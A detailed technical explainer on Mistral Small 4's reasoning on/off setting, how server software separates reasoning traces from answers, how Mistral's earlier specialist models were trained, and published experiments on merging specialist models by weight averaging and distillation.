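Mistral can't have made Small 4 just by averaging the weights of the specialist models it had released, because their dimensions don't match. Weight averaging takes the mean of each parameter and its counterparts in the other models, so the models need the same shape. Most of Small 4's parameters belong to routed experts, which have no counterpart in the earlier 24-billion-parameter models. Mistral could, however, have trained several unreleased versions with the new design and averaged those.

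If Small 4's vision encoder has the same shape as the one in Magistral Small 1.2 or Devstral Small 2, anyone could compare their parameters one by one. Identical or nearly identical values would show that Mistral had reused the encoder. The comparison would not show how the text network learned to reason or to work as a coding agent, which is the more interesting part of the merger.

A network's design reveals little about its training. Mistral built Leanstral from Small 4 and trained it further for formal proofs, but the Axolotl contribution treats the two as the same type of network, and one of its example files for "Mistral4" training loads Leanstral. Small 4's configuration could likewise be identical whichever method Mistral used to combine the specialists' abilities.

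## How the reasoning setting works

Small 4 uses the same parameters whether reasoning is on or off. The reasoning_effort setting changes only the text the model receives. A chat template, which turns a conversation and its settings into one continuous text, adds the word "none" or "high" near the start, and the model has learned to respond differently to each.

### Where the setting goes in the text

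The Hugging Face user yujiepan has posted a copy of the template as *chat_template.jinja*. It arranges the text in a fixed order. A start marker comes first, followed by the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and a list of the tools the model may use, if the request includes them. The setting comes next, as {"reasoning_effort": "none"} or {"reasoning_effort": "high"}, between two markers. The conversation follows.

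These markers are probably single tokens that a user can't produce by typing. Mistral AI's *Tokenization*, which covers older models, explains that in most versions the software inserts each marker by its token number and converts the user's text into tokens separately. If Small 4 works the same way, typing the settings marker into a message won't switch reasoning on.

The setting changes, through attention, the scores of the possible next tokens when the model starts to write. The marker that opens a reasoning trace should get a high score after "high" and a very low one after "none". The network's design doesn't give the words these meanings, so Mistral must have taught them in training, probably with many examples of answers with and without a reasoning trace. The company hasn't described this training or said whether learning one mode weakened the other.

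Mistral merged three model families into Small 4, but the reasoning setting has only two values. These correspond roughly to the instruct models and Magistral, and Devstral has no value of its own. To use Small 4 as a coding agent, a developer supplies the tools and chooses either value. The agent can therefore reason at length before a tool call, which Devstral Small 2 couldn't do.

### One question in both modes

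SGLang is another open-source server program, and its guide *Mistral Small 4* gives a worked example. The example's text is short because it has no system prompt or tools.

| Part of the text | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A marker | The same marker |
| Setting, between two markers | {"reasoning_effort": "none"} | {"reasoning_effort": "high"} |
| Question, between two markers | Solve step by step: what is 17 × 23 + 144 / 12? | The same question |
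| What the model should then write | The answer and an end marker | An opening marker, the trace, a closing marker, the answer and an end marker |

The guide shows the result with reasoning on. In the trace, the model split 17 × 23 into 340 + 51 to get 391, divided 144 by 12 to get 12, and added the two to reach 403. It then repeated nearly all of this working as a numbered list in the answer, so the user paid for it twice on an easy sum.

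The guide doesn't show the same question with reasoning off. The model would probably still have written steps in its answer, because the question asks for them. Turning reasoning off removes the separate trace but doesn't stop the model from showing its work.

Mistral AI's descriptions of "none" differ slightly. According to the model card, the model doesn't use reasoning at this setting. According to *Reasoning*, in the current API documentation, the model "thinks minimally" and the response leaves out the trace, which could mean that the model writes a very short trace and the server hides it. Anyone who runs the downloaded model can check this with one of the model card's code examples, which keeps the markers in the printed output and so would show a hidden trace.

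Mistral compares the "none" setting to Small 3.2's chat style and "high" to Magistral's wordiness. These comparisons only describe how the answers read and don't mean that Small 4 gets the same questions right. NVIDIA's *mistral-small-4-119b-2603* (2026), a copy of the launch-day model card, gives Magistral Small 1.2 as an example of the models Mistral compares with "high".

### How software separates the trace from the answer

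The model writes the trace and the answer as one stream of tokens, and the server has to split them. vLLM does this by looking for the two markers around the trace. It also handles output where one or both markers are missing.

| Markers in the output | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing | The text between them | Everything else |
| Opening only | Everything after the marker | Anything before it, normally nothing |
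| Closing only | None | All the text, without the marker |
| Neither | None | All the text |

The model can skip the reasoning trace even with reasoning on, because the template ends with the user's message and leaves the model to write the opening marker itself. A comment in vLLM's code mentions this possibility.

In the second case, the most troublesome for users, the model reaches its output limit while still reasoning and returns a long trace with no answer. An example request in vLLM's guide to Small 4 turns reasoning on and allows 4,096 tokens for planning a three-day trip to Paris. The reasoning output in Mistral's tests was longer, at roughly 4,700 tokens. A travel plan probably needs less than that, but a developer who copied the limit for a hard mathematics problem might never see an answer. One example on Mistral's model card sets an even lower limit of 1,024 tokens.

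After splitting the output, vLLM returns the trace in a field called "reasoning", and SGLang returns it in "reasoning_content". In Mistral's API, the answer's content is plain text when reasoning is off, but a list containing a "thinking" chunk and then a "text" chunk when reasoning is on.

So a developer can't always turn reasoning on by changing one word, because a program that expects plain text from Mistral's API may fail when it receives a list. Streaming, where the server sends the answer piece by piece, is harder to handle. According to Mistral AI, the pieces arrive as lists during the reasoning, then one list contains the end of the trace and the start of the answer, and the rest arrives as plain text.

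### Permitted values and defaults

The template accepts only "none" and "high", and defaults to "none" if a request omits the setting. Any other value causes an error. Mistral recommends a temperature of 0.7 with reasoning on, the same as for Magistral, and 0 to 0.7 with it off, depending on the task.

Hosts and programs that run the model don't all keep the template's default. T-Systems' hosting service and SGLang leave reasoning off unless the user asks for it. LM Studio, a program for personal computers, and Empirio Labs, another host, turn it on by default. The same question can therefore get a quick answer from one service and a slow, more expensive one from another.

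The default matters most on slow machines. In *Running Mistral Small 4 119B NVFP4 on NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported a peak of about 30 tokens per second on this small desktop computer. At that speed, an answer as long as those in Mistral's tests would take about 18 seconds with reasoning off and more than two and a half minutes with it on. LM Studio also sets the temperature to 0.15 by default, far below the 0.7 that Mistral recommends for reasoning.

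Small 4 has no low or medium reasoning effort, although some documentation lists low, medium and high for Mistral models. LiteLLM is a library that connects programs to many companies' models, and a page of its manual, *Mistral AI API*, lists the three levels for the Magistral models of June 2025. LiteLLM applies the setting by adding a system prompt to the request. The page mentions only one such prompt, so the choice of level may have made no difference. Mistral now offers the same three levels on a later model, Mistral Large 4, and warns developers that a value in the API's general list may not work with every model.

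### Who decides when to reason

According to *Native*, a page of Mistral AI's API documentation, the Magistral models always write a reasoning trace, but they perform best with a particular system prompt. The prompt for the first version told the model to draft its thoughts as if "working through an exercise on scratch paper" and then write a summary for the user. Mistral used the same prompt during reinforcement learning, according to the model card.

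Mistral's API added the reasoning prompt automatically, but a developer's own system prompt replaced it. A company that wrote instructions for a customer-service assistant therefore had to copy the reasoning instructions into them or accept worse results. Small 4's setting has its own place in the template, so developers can write any system prompt and still turn reasoning on or off.

Small 4 marks its reasoning traces with special tokens, as Magistral Small 1.2 did. The first Magistral used tags made of ordinary characters. If a user's message contained the same tag, for example in a question about the tags, software could mistake it for the start of a trace. Mistral AI said special tokens would prevent this confusion.

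Whoever sends a request to Small 4 decides whether the model should reason, for example by clicking a button in a chat application or setting the value in a program. The model doesn't choose the mode, but with reasoning on it can keep the trace short, as it did for the sum above.

A company could automate the choice with a program that guesses how hard each request is and sets the effort to match. Like a router between separate models, the program could guess wrong, but its mistakes are easier to correct. If the quick answer looks poor, the program can resend the request with "high", and the company doesn't need a second model in memory. Some developers still prefer to keep several models. vLLM's Semantic Router has a feature called Fusion that sends a request to several models, uses a judge to compare their answers and combines them into one.

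Changing the setting in the middle of a conversation can slow the next response. Servers often save the keys and values from one request so that they don't have to process the same opening text again in the next. Each token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it, and the setting comes before the whole conversation. When a developer changes it, the server can reuse only its work on the system prompt and the tool list. In a coding session with 100,000 tokens of files and test results, turning reasoning on for one difficult step means processing almost all of them again. Merging the models therefore doesn't remove the delay that came with switching between separate ones.

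The template also includes only one reasoning setting for the entire conversation. If a user asks five quick questions and then turns reasoning on, the model receives the word "high" followed by five answers without reasoning traces. Mistral hasn't said whether it trained the model on such mixed conversations.

### Earlier traces in long sessions

A coding agent's session consists of many requests. Each time the model calls a tool, the agent software runs it and sends the whole conversation back with the result. If the software includes the earlier reasoning traces, the template puts each one before the answer or tool call that followed it. The template never removes a trace, so the developer decides whether the model's input includes its earlier reasoning.

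Mistral's advice on keeping reasoning traces has changed. For Magistral Small 1.0 and 1.2, it said developers could keep the traces or only the final answers. In its current documentation, it tells developers to always send the traces back and warns that removing them "significantly degrades output quality". The accompanying code uses Mistral Large 4, but the advice isn't limited to that model. Mistral gives no measurements, so developers can't tell how much quality Small 4 would lose.

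The advice makes sense for agents. Suppose a model is looking for the cause of a failed test and works out in its third trace that one suspicious function never runs. It then opens a different file without mentioning the function. If the software drops the trace, the conversation contains only the commands and their results, and the model may investigate the same function again at step ten.

However, keeping every trace uses up the context. If each response were as long as the reasoning output in Mistral's tests, about 56 responses would fill the 262,144 positions, even without any code or test results. Many steps in an agent's work need much less reasoning than a test question, but a long session could still run out of room. Mistral doesn't explain which traces a developer should remove first when that happens.

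Developers can also easily lose the traces by accident. In the tool example on its model card, Mistral gives the model a calculator and a picture of some equations. When the model calls the calculator, the code saves only the tool call from the model's message. This is harmless in the example because reasoning is off. A developer who copied the code and changed the reasoning setting from "none" to "high" would lose every trace that came before a tool call, which the current documentation warns against.

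### Faults in the first weeks

Mistral added the setting to its own software before the release. Releasebot's *Mistral Common Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates the addition to 13 March, in version 1.10.0 of Mistral Common, the company's library for turning conversations into tokens. Other software and the documentation were updated later.

On release day, Willison tried Small 4 through Mistral's API but couldn't find instructions in the documentation for setting the reasoning effort. He added a link to a new page about it on 23 March, a week later. An early version of the instructions, Mistral AI's *Adjustable*, explained the two values but noted that Mistral's programming library didn't yet support the setting for its agent service.

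People who ran the model themselves had different problems. On the launch-day model card, Mistral AI told them to use a special version of vLLM that corrected the code for reading tool calls and reasoning traces. It expected the standard version to include these corrections within one or two weeks. The Mistral engineer juliendenize submitted a first group of changes the same day in *Fix some Mistral parser issues* (2026), and vLLM's developers accepted them on 17 March. These changes mostly concerned tool calls, and some replaced checks that could crash the program.

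Two days later, the DGX Spark owner on NVIDIA's forum was still getting an error because vLLM was passing the reasoning setting to the Transformers library, which didn't recognize it and rejected the request. The user posted a patch that sent the setting to Mistral Common instead.

The remaining corrections seem to have taken longer than Mistral expected. vLLM now recommends version 0.20.0 or later for Small 4, because earlier versions can load the model but have trouble with its tool calls and traces. Version 0.20.0 added support for a grammar, a set of rules that limits which tokens the model can write next so that a trace has its markers in the right places. Releasebot dates Mistral's release of the grammar to 29 April, six weeks after the launch.

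On the same day, Mistral changed its library to accept a user message straight after a tool result. The old rule against this could block a correction from someone who had interrupted an agent.

These problems make some early impressions of Small 4 hard to interpret. Willison asked the model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and it produced a mangled, upside-down bicycle and a bird made of grey curves. Since he hadn't found the reasoning setting, the model probably drew this with reasoning off, so the picture isn't evidence about the reasoning mode, which was supposed to replace Magistral.

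## How the earlier specialist models were trained

Mistral has not published a training recipe for Small 4, but its technical reports on Magistral, Pixtral 12B and the first two versions of Devstral Small describe how it taught each skill separately. For Magistral, Mistral also tested how training in one skill affected others. Those tests are its most direct published evidence on whether the skills can share one set of parameters. A fourth report covers Ministral 3, which still had separate instruct and reasoning versions.

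Mistral has since replaced all the specialists in these reports. It deprecated the last Magistral Small on 30 April 2026 and names Small 4 as its replacement. It replaced Magistral Medium with a later merged model with 128 billion parameters, described in Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*. The sources for the other replacements in the table are ChangeRadar's copy of Mistral's deprecation list and, for Devstral Small 1.0, Mistral AI's page on that model.

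| Model | Starting point | Main training | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral Medium | Mistral Medium 3 | Reinforcement learning | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
| Magistral Small | Mistral Small 3 series | Imitation of Magistral Medium, then reinforcement learning | Mistral Small 4 |
| Devstral Small 1.0 and 1.1 | Mistral Small 3 series | Imitation of recorded coding sessions, then reinforcement learning | Mistral Medium 3.5 for 1.0, Mistral Small 4 for 1.1 |
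| Pixtral 12B | Mistral Nemo and a new vision encoder | Documents with images and text, then instructions | Ministral 3 14B |
| Ministral 3 | Mistral Small 3.1, cut down | Distillation, then separate instruct and reasoning training | None as of June 2026 |

### Learning from groups of attempts

Mistral AI built Magistral Medium from Mistral Medium 3, an instruct model, using reinforcement learning alone to train it to reason, without reasoning traces from other models. It used a modified form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek had used for its reasoning models.

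In each round, the model writes several answers to the same problem and a program scores them. The training procedure, GRPO, compares each score with the group's average, then makes the tokens in better answers more likely and those in worse answers less likely. Using the group average avoids the second model that some older methods need to estimate the expected score.

The score depends on format, correctness, language and length. An answer must start with a single block of reasoning between tags, then give its result in a box for mathematics or a code block for programming. An answer that follows these rules gets 0.1. Otherwise it scores 0, and the program doesn't check it further.

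A correct result adds 0.9 to the score. For mathematics, the program compares the result with a reference answer and accepts different ways of writing the same value. For code, it runs the solution on 20 randomly chosen tests, and the solution must pass all of them. Mistral tried giving partial credit for passing some of the tests. This let training use more of the attempts, but the model did about 2% worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems.

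The answer gets another 0.1 if the problem, the reasoning and the final answer are all in the same language. In early experiments without this reward, the model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages so that the model could practise keeping to one language. The program also subtracts up to 0.1 from answers that come close to the maximum length. During training, Mistral raised the threshold for this penalty from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then 32,000, which left room for longer reasoning.

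Suppose the model makes four attempts at a mathematics problem, none of them near the length limit. Their average reward, μ, is 0.575.

| Attempt | Reward r | r − μ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all in the user's language | 1.1 | +0.525 |
| Correct, but the reasoning is in another language | 1.0 | +0.425 |
| Wrong, with the right format and language | 0.2 | −0.375 |
| No tags around the reasoning | 0 | −0.575 |

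Standard GRPO divides the last column by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, to get each attempt's "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Very easy and very hard problems tend to have a small σ, because nearly all the attempts get the same score. Dividing by it gives those problems extra weight. Mistral therefore subtracts only the group average at first, and then rescales the results across a larger batch of answers to many problems:

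Aᵢ = rᵢ − μ

Âᵢ = (Aᵢ − average of A in the batch) / (standard deviation of A in the batch)

When Mistral compared different ways of scaling the advantages, it found no significant difference in the results.

The next step applies an answer's advantage to each of its tokens. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Training tries to increase the average, over all tokens, of:

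min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × Â)

The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. Once a token in a good answer has become more likely by the fraction ε_high, raising its probability further in that update brings no gain. This prevents sudden large changes, but it also limits how quickly unusual ideas can become more likely. With ε_high at 0.28, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 64%, while one with a probability of 1% can only reach 1.28%. Mistral raised ε_high to between 0.26 and 0.28 for Magistral Medium, and to 0.3 for Magistral Small, so that the probability of rare but useful steps could grow faster.

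Mistral made three other changes to standard GRPO. It gave every token in a group equal weight, because averaging each answer separately makes a token in a long answer count for less. It dropped groups in which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, since they contain nothing to compare. It also removed a penalty for becoming too different from the original model, because the model changed a lot regardless and calculating the penalty meant keeping a second copy of the model running.

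The training problems had to be hard enough to teach something but not so hard that every attempt failed. Mistral started with 699,000 mathematics problems and removed those that were incomplete or difficult to check automatically, which left 501,000. An older model, Mistral Large 2, then tried each problem 16 times, and Mistral dropped the ones it never solved or solved too easily. The company trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest and used this stronger model to grade the whole original set again. This second pass recovered many good problems that had been dropped only because they were too hard for Mistral Large 2. The final set had 38,000 mathematics problems, alongside 35,000 programming problems.

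### The results and the smaller model

Magistral Medium's scores rose on every test that Mistral AI reports for it, most of all in competition mathematics and programming.

| Test | Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral Medium |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 26.8 | 73.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.2 | 64.9 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.0 | 94.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.6 | 70.8 |
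| LiveCodeBench v5 | 29.1 | 59.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 30.0 | 50.3 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming exercises) | 28.9 | 47.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, text only) | 4.4 | 9.0 |

Mistral trained Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, to imitate reasoning traces from the larger Magistral Medium. It collected correct traces from Magistral Medium's own training and had that model answer a broad set of additional prompts. Mistral included 10% ordinary instruction data to preserve Magistral Small's other abilities, then applied a round of reinforcement learning. The starting model is Mistral Small 3 in the report but Mistral Small 3.1 in the model card.

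Mistral also trained versions of the small model with only one of the two steps. Imitation alone scored 65.4 on AIME 2024 and reinforcement learning alone scored 65.8, while the two together reached 70.7. On LiveCodeBench v5, the scores in the same order were 52.2, 46.4 and 55.8. Reinforcement learning alone did slightly better than the combination on GPQA, with 68.8 against 68.2.

By June 2025, Mistral could teach a model to reason by training it to imitate the reasoning traces of a model of a different size. This works even when the two models have different shapes, which would rule out averaging their parameters. Mistral could have used Magistral to teach Small 4 this way, although it hasn't said that it did.

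### What reasoning training did to other skills

Magistral's reinforcement learning used only text problems from mathematics and competitive programming. Mistral had removed the penalty for moving away from the original model, so nothing in the method directly protected the model's other abilities, and training could easily have made them worse.

Mistral AI trained one copy of its 24-billion-parameter model only on mathematics and another only on code to test how far reasoning carries over between subjects. The last row of the table shows the version of Magistral Small trained only with reinforcement learning, apparently on both kinds of problem.

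| Reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 22.7 |
| Mathematics only | 62.5 | 38.3 |
| Code only | 49.7 | 42.7 |
| Mathematics and code | 65.8 | 46.4 |

Mathematics training raised the coding score by 15.6 points, more than three-quarters of the 20 points that code training added. Code training raised the mathematics score by 17.5 points, a little over half of the gain from mathematics training. This agrees with Lample's later remark that learning to reason about mathematics helps a model reason about code.

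The model trained on both subjects beat each single-subject model in its own subject. This is encouraging for combining skills in one model, because training on each subject seems to have improved performance in the other. But Mistral doesn't make this comparison, and the combined training run may have been longer or used different settings.

After training on text alone, the model's score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, rose by 5 points to 70%. Mistral had expected that this training might make the model worse at understanding images. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test, the score rose by 4.4 points to 57.9% on one version and by 12 points to 52.1% on another, where the question itself is part of the image. Mistral reports no loss on "most benchmarks", so there may have been a small loss on some.

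The biggest gains were on science questions that need reasoning in words. In one example, Magistral Medium had to decide which arrow in a drawing of water molecules pointed to a hydrogen bond. It went through the arrows one at a time, ruled out those inside a single molecule and chose the one between two molecules. It had learned to write this kind of trace from text problems. Even so, Magistral had no image input until version 1.2.

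Tool use and instruction following changed little after reasoning training. On Mistral's internal test of calling outside functions, the score went from 87.2 to 87.4. On its corrected version of IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the score went from 86.8 to 87.4. These differences are too small to count as improvements, but they are good evidence that reasoning training did not seriously damage either skill.

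The tests don't show whether Magistral could still give short, direct answers, which Small 4 has to do when reasoning is off. An analysis of the small model's parameters suggests that a large part of what reinforcement learning taught it was to write longer answers. Mistral found the two main directions in which training had moved the parameters and tested nearby versions of the model. In one direction, the answers became longer and the reward rose with the logarithm of their length, so each doubling in length added roughly the same amount of reward.

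### Coding agents

Magistral's training included short, self-contained programming problems, whereas Devstral learned from recordings of a coding agent working on existing projects.

The team ran an agent on tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of software problems with environments where the agent can run code. To run the agent, the team used OpenHands, a program made by All Hands AI for this purpose. Each recorded session alternates between reasoning and actions. For a bug report, the agent might say where it expects the fault to be, search for the function, open the file, change a line and run the tests. After each session, the team ran unit tests, which check individual parts of a program, to see whether the final change worked.

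The 24-billion-parameter model then learned to imitate these recordings, first from a large set that had passed a rough quality check and then from only those that passed the strictest check. The team added some ordinary text to preserve the model's general understanding of language. Finally, the model worked through more tasks itself, and the team used the results for reinforcement learning.

The report doesn't identify the model that produced the first recordings or explain the rewards in the last stage. It also calls the starting model Mistral Small 3 instead of 3.1, as the Magistral report does.

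Given up to three attempts at each problem, Devstral Small solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. It solved 43.0% on the first attempt. With a limit of 30 steps, the model had too little time to explore and solved only 36.8%, but raising the limit from 50 steps to 100 made no difference. In a separate test with four independent attempts at each problem, at least one attempt succeeded on about 62% of problems, so the model could solve many problems that it usually got wrong.

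For the second version, in July 2025, the team improved the training data. The first model was trained on sessions from a single agent program, so the team imitated the formats of several others and included two ways of writing tool calls. The report shows the improvement only in a chart, but BazaarLink, which resells access to models, gives a score of 53.6%.

In December 2025, Mistral AI reported 68.0% for Devstral Small 2, which has the same number of parameters, and 72.2% for the larger Devstral 2. The announcement doesn't explain how the company achieved these scores, and NVIDIA lists the training data for Devstral 2 as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore know least about how the coding models closest to Small 4 were trained.

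The Devstral report is also less useful than Magistral's on merging. It has no before-and-after scores for mathematics, conversation or instruction following, so readers can't tell what the model lost by specializing in code. Mistral had removed the vision encoder, so it couldn't test image input. The report argues that software engineering is fundamentally different from competitive programming. If so, Magistral's good results on programming puzzles don't show that reasoning training combines equally well with agent training.

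### Adding images to a text model

Mistral trained Pixtral's vision encoder from scratch to accept images in their original size and shape. Agrawal, Antoniak, Bou Hanna and colleagues (2024) explain in *Pixtral 12B* that the usual encoders worked at a small fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, which makes a page of small print unreadable. Other developers got around this by cutting a large image into tiles and encoding each tile separately.

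A photo of 640 by 480 pixels becomes a grid of 40 by 30 patches, each 16 pixels wide. Turned on its side, the photo has the same number of patches, so the encoder distinguishes the two shapes by marking the end of every row with a special token. To encode each patch's position, it splits the vectors that attention compares into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair. The angle depends on the patch's row for half of the pairs and on its column for the other half. When attention compares a patch at (p, q) with another at (r, s), their positions affect the result only through the differences p − r and q − s, so position has the same effect on two neighbouring patches anywhere in an image of any size.

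The projector between the image encoder and the language model is a small two-layer network. Mistral trained the combined model on a large collection of documents in which text and images alternate, then trained it to follow instructions. Mistral doesn't explain what task it used to train the encoder.

To test the design, Mistral attached its own encoder and an existing one, CLIPA, to the same language model in turn and briefly trained each combination. CLIPA received each image either shrunk or split into 25 tiles. Mistral's encoder did much better on charts and documents, and about as well as CLIPA on questions about ordinary photos.

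Mistral claims that Pixtral gained vision without becoming worse at text, but the evidence in *Pixtral 12B* is indirect. Its table of text results compares the model with four others that read images. Pixtral did best on three of the four tests and narrowly lost to Meta's Llama 3.2 11B on mathematics, 48.1 to 48.3. The table omits Mistral Nemo, the text model inside Pixtral, so it doesn't show directly whether adding vision made the model worse at text.

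Mistral later found a way to add vision to a new model with less training. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team copied the encoder from Mistral Small 3.1, left it unchanged throughout training, and trained only a new connection to each language model. Mistral may have done the same for Small 4, but it trained a new encoder from scratch for Medium 3.5.

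### Separate instruct and reasoning models from one base

Ministral 3 is the documented relative closest in time to Small 4, and its training relied heavily on distillation. Mistral started with the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 and removed the layers and dimensions that seemed to matter least, which left 14 billion parameters. It then trained the smaller network to match the original's predictions. Repeating the process produced models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters.

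In ordinary training, a model learns only which token actually came next. In this kind of distillation, it also learns how likely the teacher considered every alternative. If the text continues with "bug", the teacher might have given "bug" 60%, "error" 30% and "problem" 5%, and the student learns that all three would make sense. The training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

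sum over all tokens v of p_teacher(v) × log(p_teacher(v) / p_student(v))

The student can have a completely different architecture from the teacher, but the two need the same vocabulary so that their probabilities can be compared token by token. Ministral 3 and Small 4 both have vocabularies of about 131,000 tokens. If Magistral and Devstral use the same one, Mistral could have distilled them into Small 4 directly. *Ministral 3* does not describe averaging checkpoints or using several specialists to teach a single model.

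Surprisingly, Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher during initial training than the larger and more capable Mistral Medium 3, although Medium 3 was the better teacher in post-training. A post-trained teacher also gave better results in mathematics and code than its base version, even during the student's initial training. A company that already has good specialists can therefore use them early in the training of a new model.

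Mistral made separate instruct and reasoning versions from each finished base model. The instruct version first learned from Mistral Medium 3's answers. It then generated pairs of answers, and a separate model estimated which answer in each pair people would prefer. Mistral trained the instruct version towards the preferred answers. Any answer stuck in endless repetition was automatically treated as the worse of its pair.

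Mistral trained the reasoning version by reinforcement learning with Magistral's recipe, first on mathematics, code and visual problems and then on general requests. In the second stage, a language model judged each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria met. This stage improved conversation and instruction following, while scores in science and mathematics stayed the same or rose. The reasoning models were still weaker in conversation, so Mistral finished with the same kind of preference training it used for the instruct version, hiding the reasoning traces from the model that judged the answers. Chat scores rose substantially for the two larger sizes, but the smallest barely improved on public tests.

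When the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained only to imitate written reasoning traces, it became wordy and often repeated itself endlessly. Mistral switched to distillation from Magistral Small 1.2, which made the model less wordy and the later reinforcement learning more stable. This is a documented case of Mistral using a Magistral model to train a newer one, three months before Small 4.

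Mistral also tried to give its instruct models some of the reasoning ability by adding long reasoning traces to their training data. The more traces it added, the better the models did in science and mathematics. But they also began to think aloud in their normal answers, repeatedly second-guessing themselves and changing direction. In one example, a model working on a number problem kept interrupting itself with "Wait" before it gave the result. Mistral considered this unnatural for a general chat model. The experiment shows that the reasoning and chat styles conflict, even though the underlying skills seem to support each other.

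The reasoning version's training data points to a possible solution. It mixed short answers from the general instruction data with long traces, and each long trace came with a system prompt containing instructions to reason. A model trained on this mixture can learn to reason at length when prompted to and answer briefly otherwise, much as Small 4 does with its "high" and "none" settings. Mistral doesn't report how well the Ministral reasoning models answered without that prompt, and it still released a separate instruct model for each size.

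## Experiments on turning several specialists into one model

Mistral has not disclosed which method it used to combine the specialists' abilities in Small 4. Other developers' published experiments with the main candidate methods give an idea of how much of a specialist's skill each can keep, but they can't show which one Mistral chose.

In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) sort the methods for combining specialists by what they reuse. Weight averaging and its variants reuse the specialists' parameters. Pooled post-training reuses their data and tasks but doesn't need the specialists themselves. Distillation uses the specialists as teachers and normally needs their tasks too.

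### Averaging the parameters

Weight averaging treats each model as a long list of numbers and takes the average at every position. If θ₁ to θ_K are the parameters of K specialists, and the weights w add up to 1, the new model is:

θ_new = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_Kθ_K

Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the model that all the specialists started from. Reasoning training raises it to 0.56, while coding and instruction training leave it at 0.50. The plain average of the three specialists is 0.52, which keeps a third of the change. With five specialists, if only one had changed the parameter, the average would keep a fifth.

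A variant called task arithmetic avoids some of this dilution. It adds up the changes that the specialists made to the starting model, θ₀, and multiplies the sum by a number λ:

θ_new = θ₀ + λ × [(θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀) + … + (θ_K − θ₀)]

With λ = 1/K, this is the plain average. With λ = 0.6, the parameter in the example becomes 0.536. A larger λ keeps more of each change, but it can push a parameter too far if several specialists moved it in the same direction.

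Both methods need specialists with a common starting point, because parameters in the same position can do different things in different networks. One network might detect brackets with its first unit and quotation marks with its second, while another does the reverse. Both networks work, but averaging them produces two identical units that each partly detect both. Specialists trained from the same checkpoint usually still use the same units for the same functions.

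The models also need the same shape, which rules out the specialists Mistral had released. Magistral Small and the small Devstral models are dense, meaning each token passes through all of the language network's parameters, so they have no counterparts to Small 4's routed experts. Three 24-billion-parameter models contain 72 billion parameters in total, fewer than the 119 billion in Small 4.

Unreleased specialists trained from an early version of Small 4 would have had the same shape and the same starting point. The mixture-of-experts design doesn't prevent averaging, since Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) averaged five mixture-of-experts specialists in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*.

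### Command A

*Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere, a Canadian company, built a 111-billion-parameter model by averaging specialist models. Cohere first trained a general instruct model. Separate teams then trained six specialists from it, for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, long documents and answering from retrieved documents. Cohere averaged the six, trained six more specialists from the result and averaged those too. It then trained the averaged model further to suit human preferences, a final stage it calls polishing.

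The company chose the weights largely by trial and error. Giving a specialist more weight usually made the merged model better at that specialist's subject, but it was hard to predict how much worse the model would get at the others. More complicated formulas, including task arithmetic, did not significantly improve the results.

On average, the combined model scored 1.8% lower than the specialists, and it stayed within 2.5% of the best specialist on the great majority of measures. Scores fell least for general abilities and answering from documents, and most for code. In mathematics, they fell by a few percentage points or less on most tests.

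Cohere also tested its code specialist against the finished model.

| Test | Code specialist | Finished Command A |
|---|---|---|
| Translating COBOL to Python | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Spider (database queries, development set) | 85.5 | 79.5 |
| MBPP+ (short Python problems) | 87.0 | 86.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 24.9 | 26.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23.4 | 26.8 |
| Aider Polyglot | 8.9 | 14.7 |

The finished model lost some narrow skills, such as COBOL, and did better at editing existing code, which Cohere had not specifically trained for. But these changes can't be attributed to averaging alone, because Cohere polished the model afterwards. Polishing raised the rate at which human judges preferred the model's code answers to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 30.0% to 46.8%. Cohere also found that a little gentle training after averaging brought many scores back to the specialists' level or higher.

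When Cohere averaged its specialists, some of them made the merged model worse at the others' subjects. Small differences in how two teams formatted the same kind of data could cause this. The teams therefore added some data from the other subjects to each specialist's training, and Cohere concluded that consistency between specialists mattered more than how good each one was. The strongest reasoning models sometimes made the merged model worse. Magistral and Devstral came from separate projects with different instructions and output formats, so they might have averaged poorly even if their weight shapes had matched Small 4's.

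Plain averaging did much worse in experiments on smaller models by Wu and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning to train five specialists from Qwen3-8B, for mathematics, science, code, instruction following and tool use. The starting model averaged 42.0 on eight tests, and the specialists averaged 53.8 on the tests in their own subjects. The plain average of the five specialists scored 43.9, losing nearly all the gain. Task arithmetic with λ = 0.6 scored 53.7.

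A larger λ also made the model produce reasoning traces more often when it was set to answer directly. Like Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a trace. As Wu and colleagues raised λ from 0.3 to 1.0 in the direct mode, the share of answers with an unwanted trace rose from almost none to about two-thirds, and the average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to 7,300.

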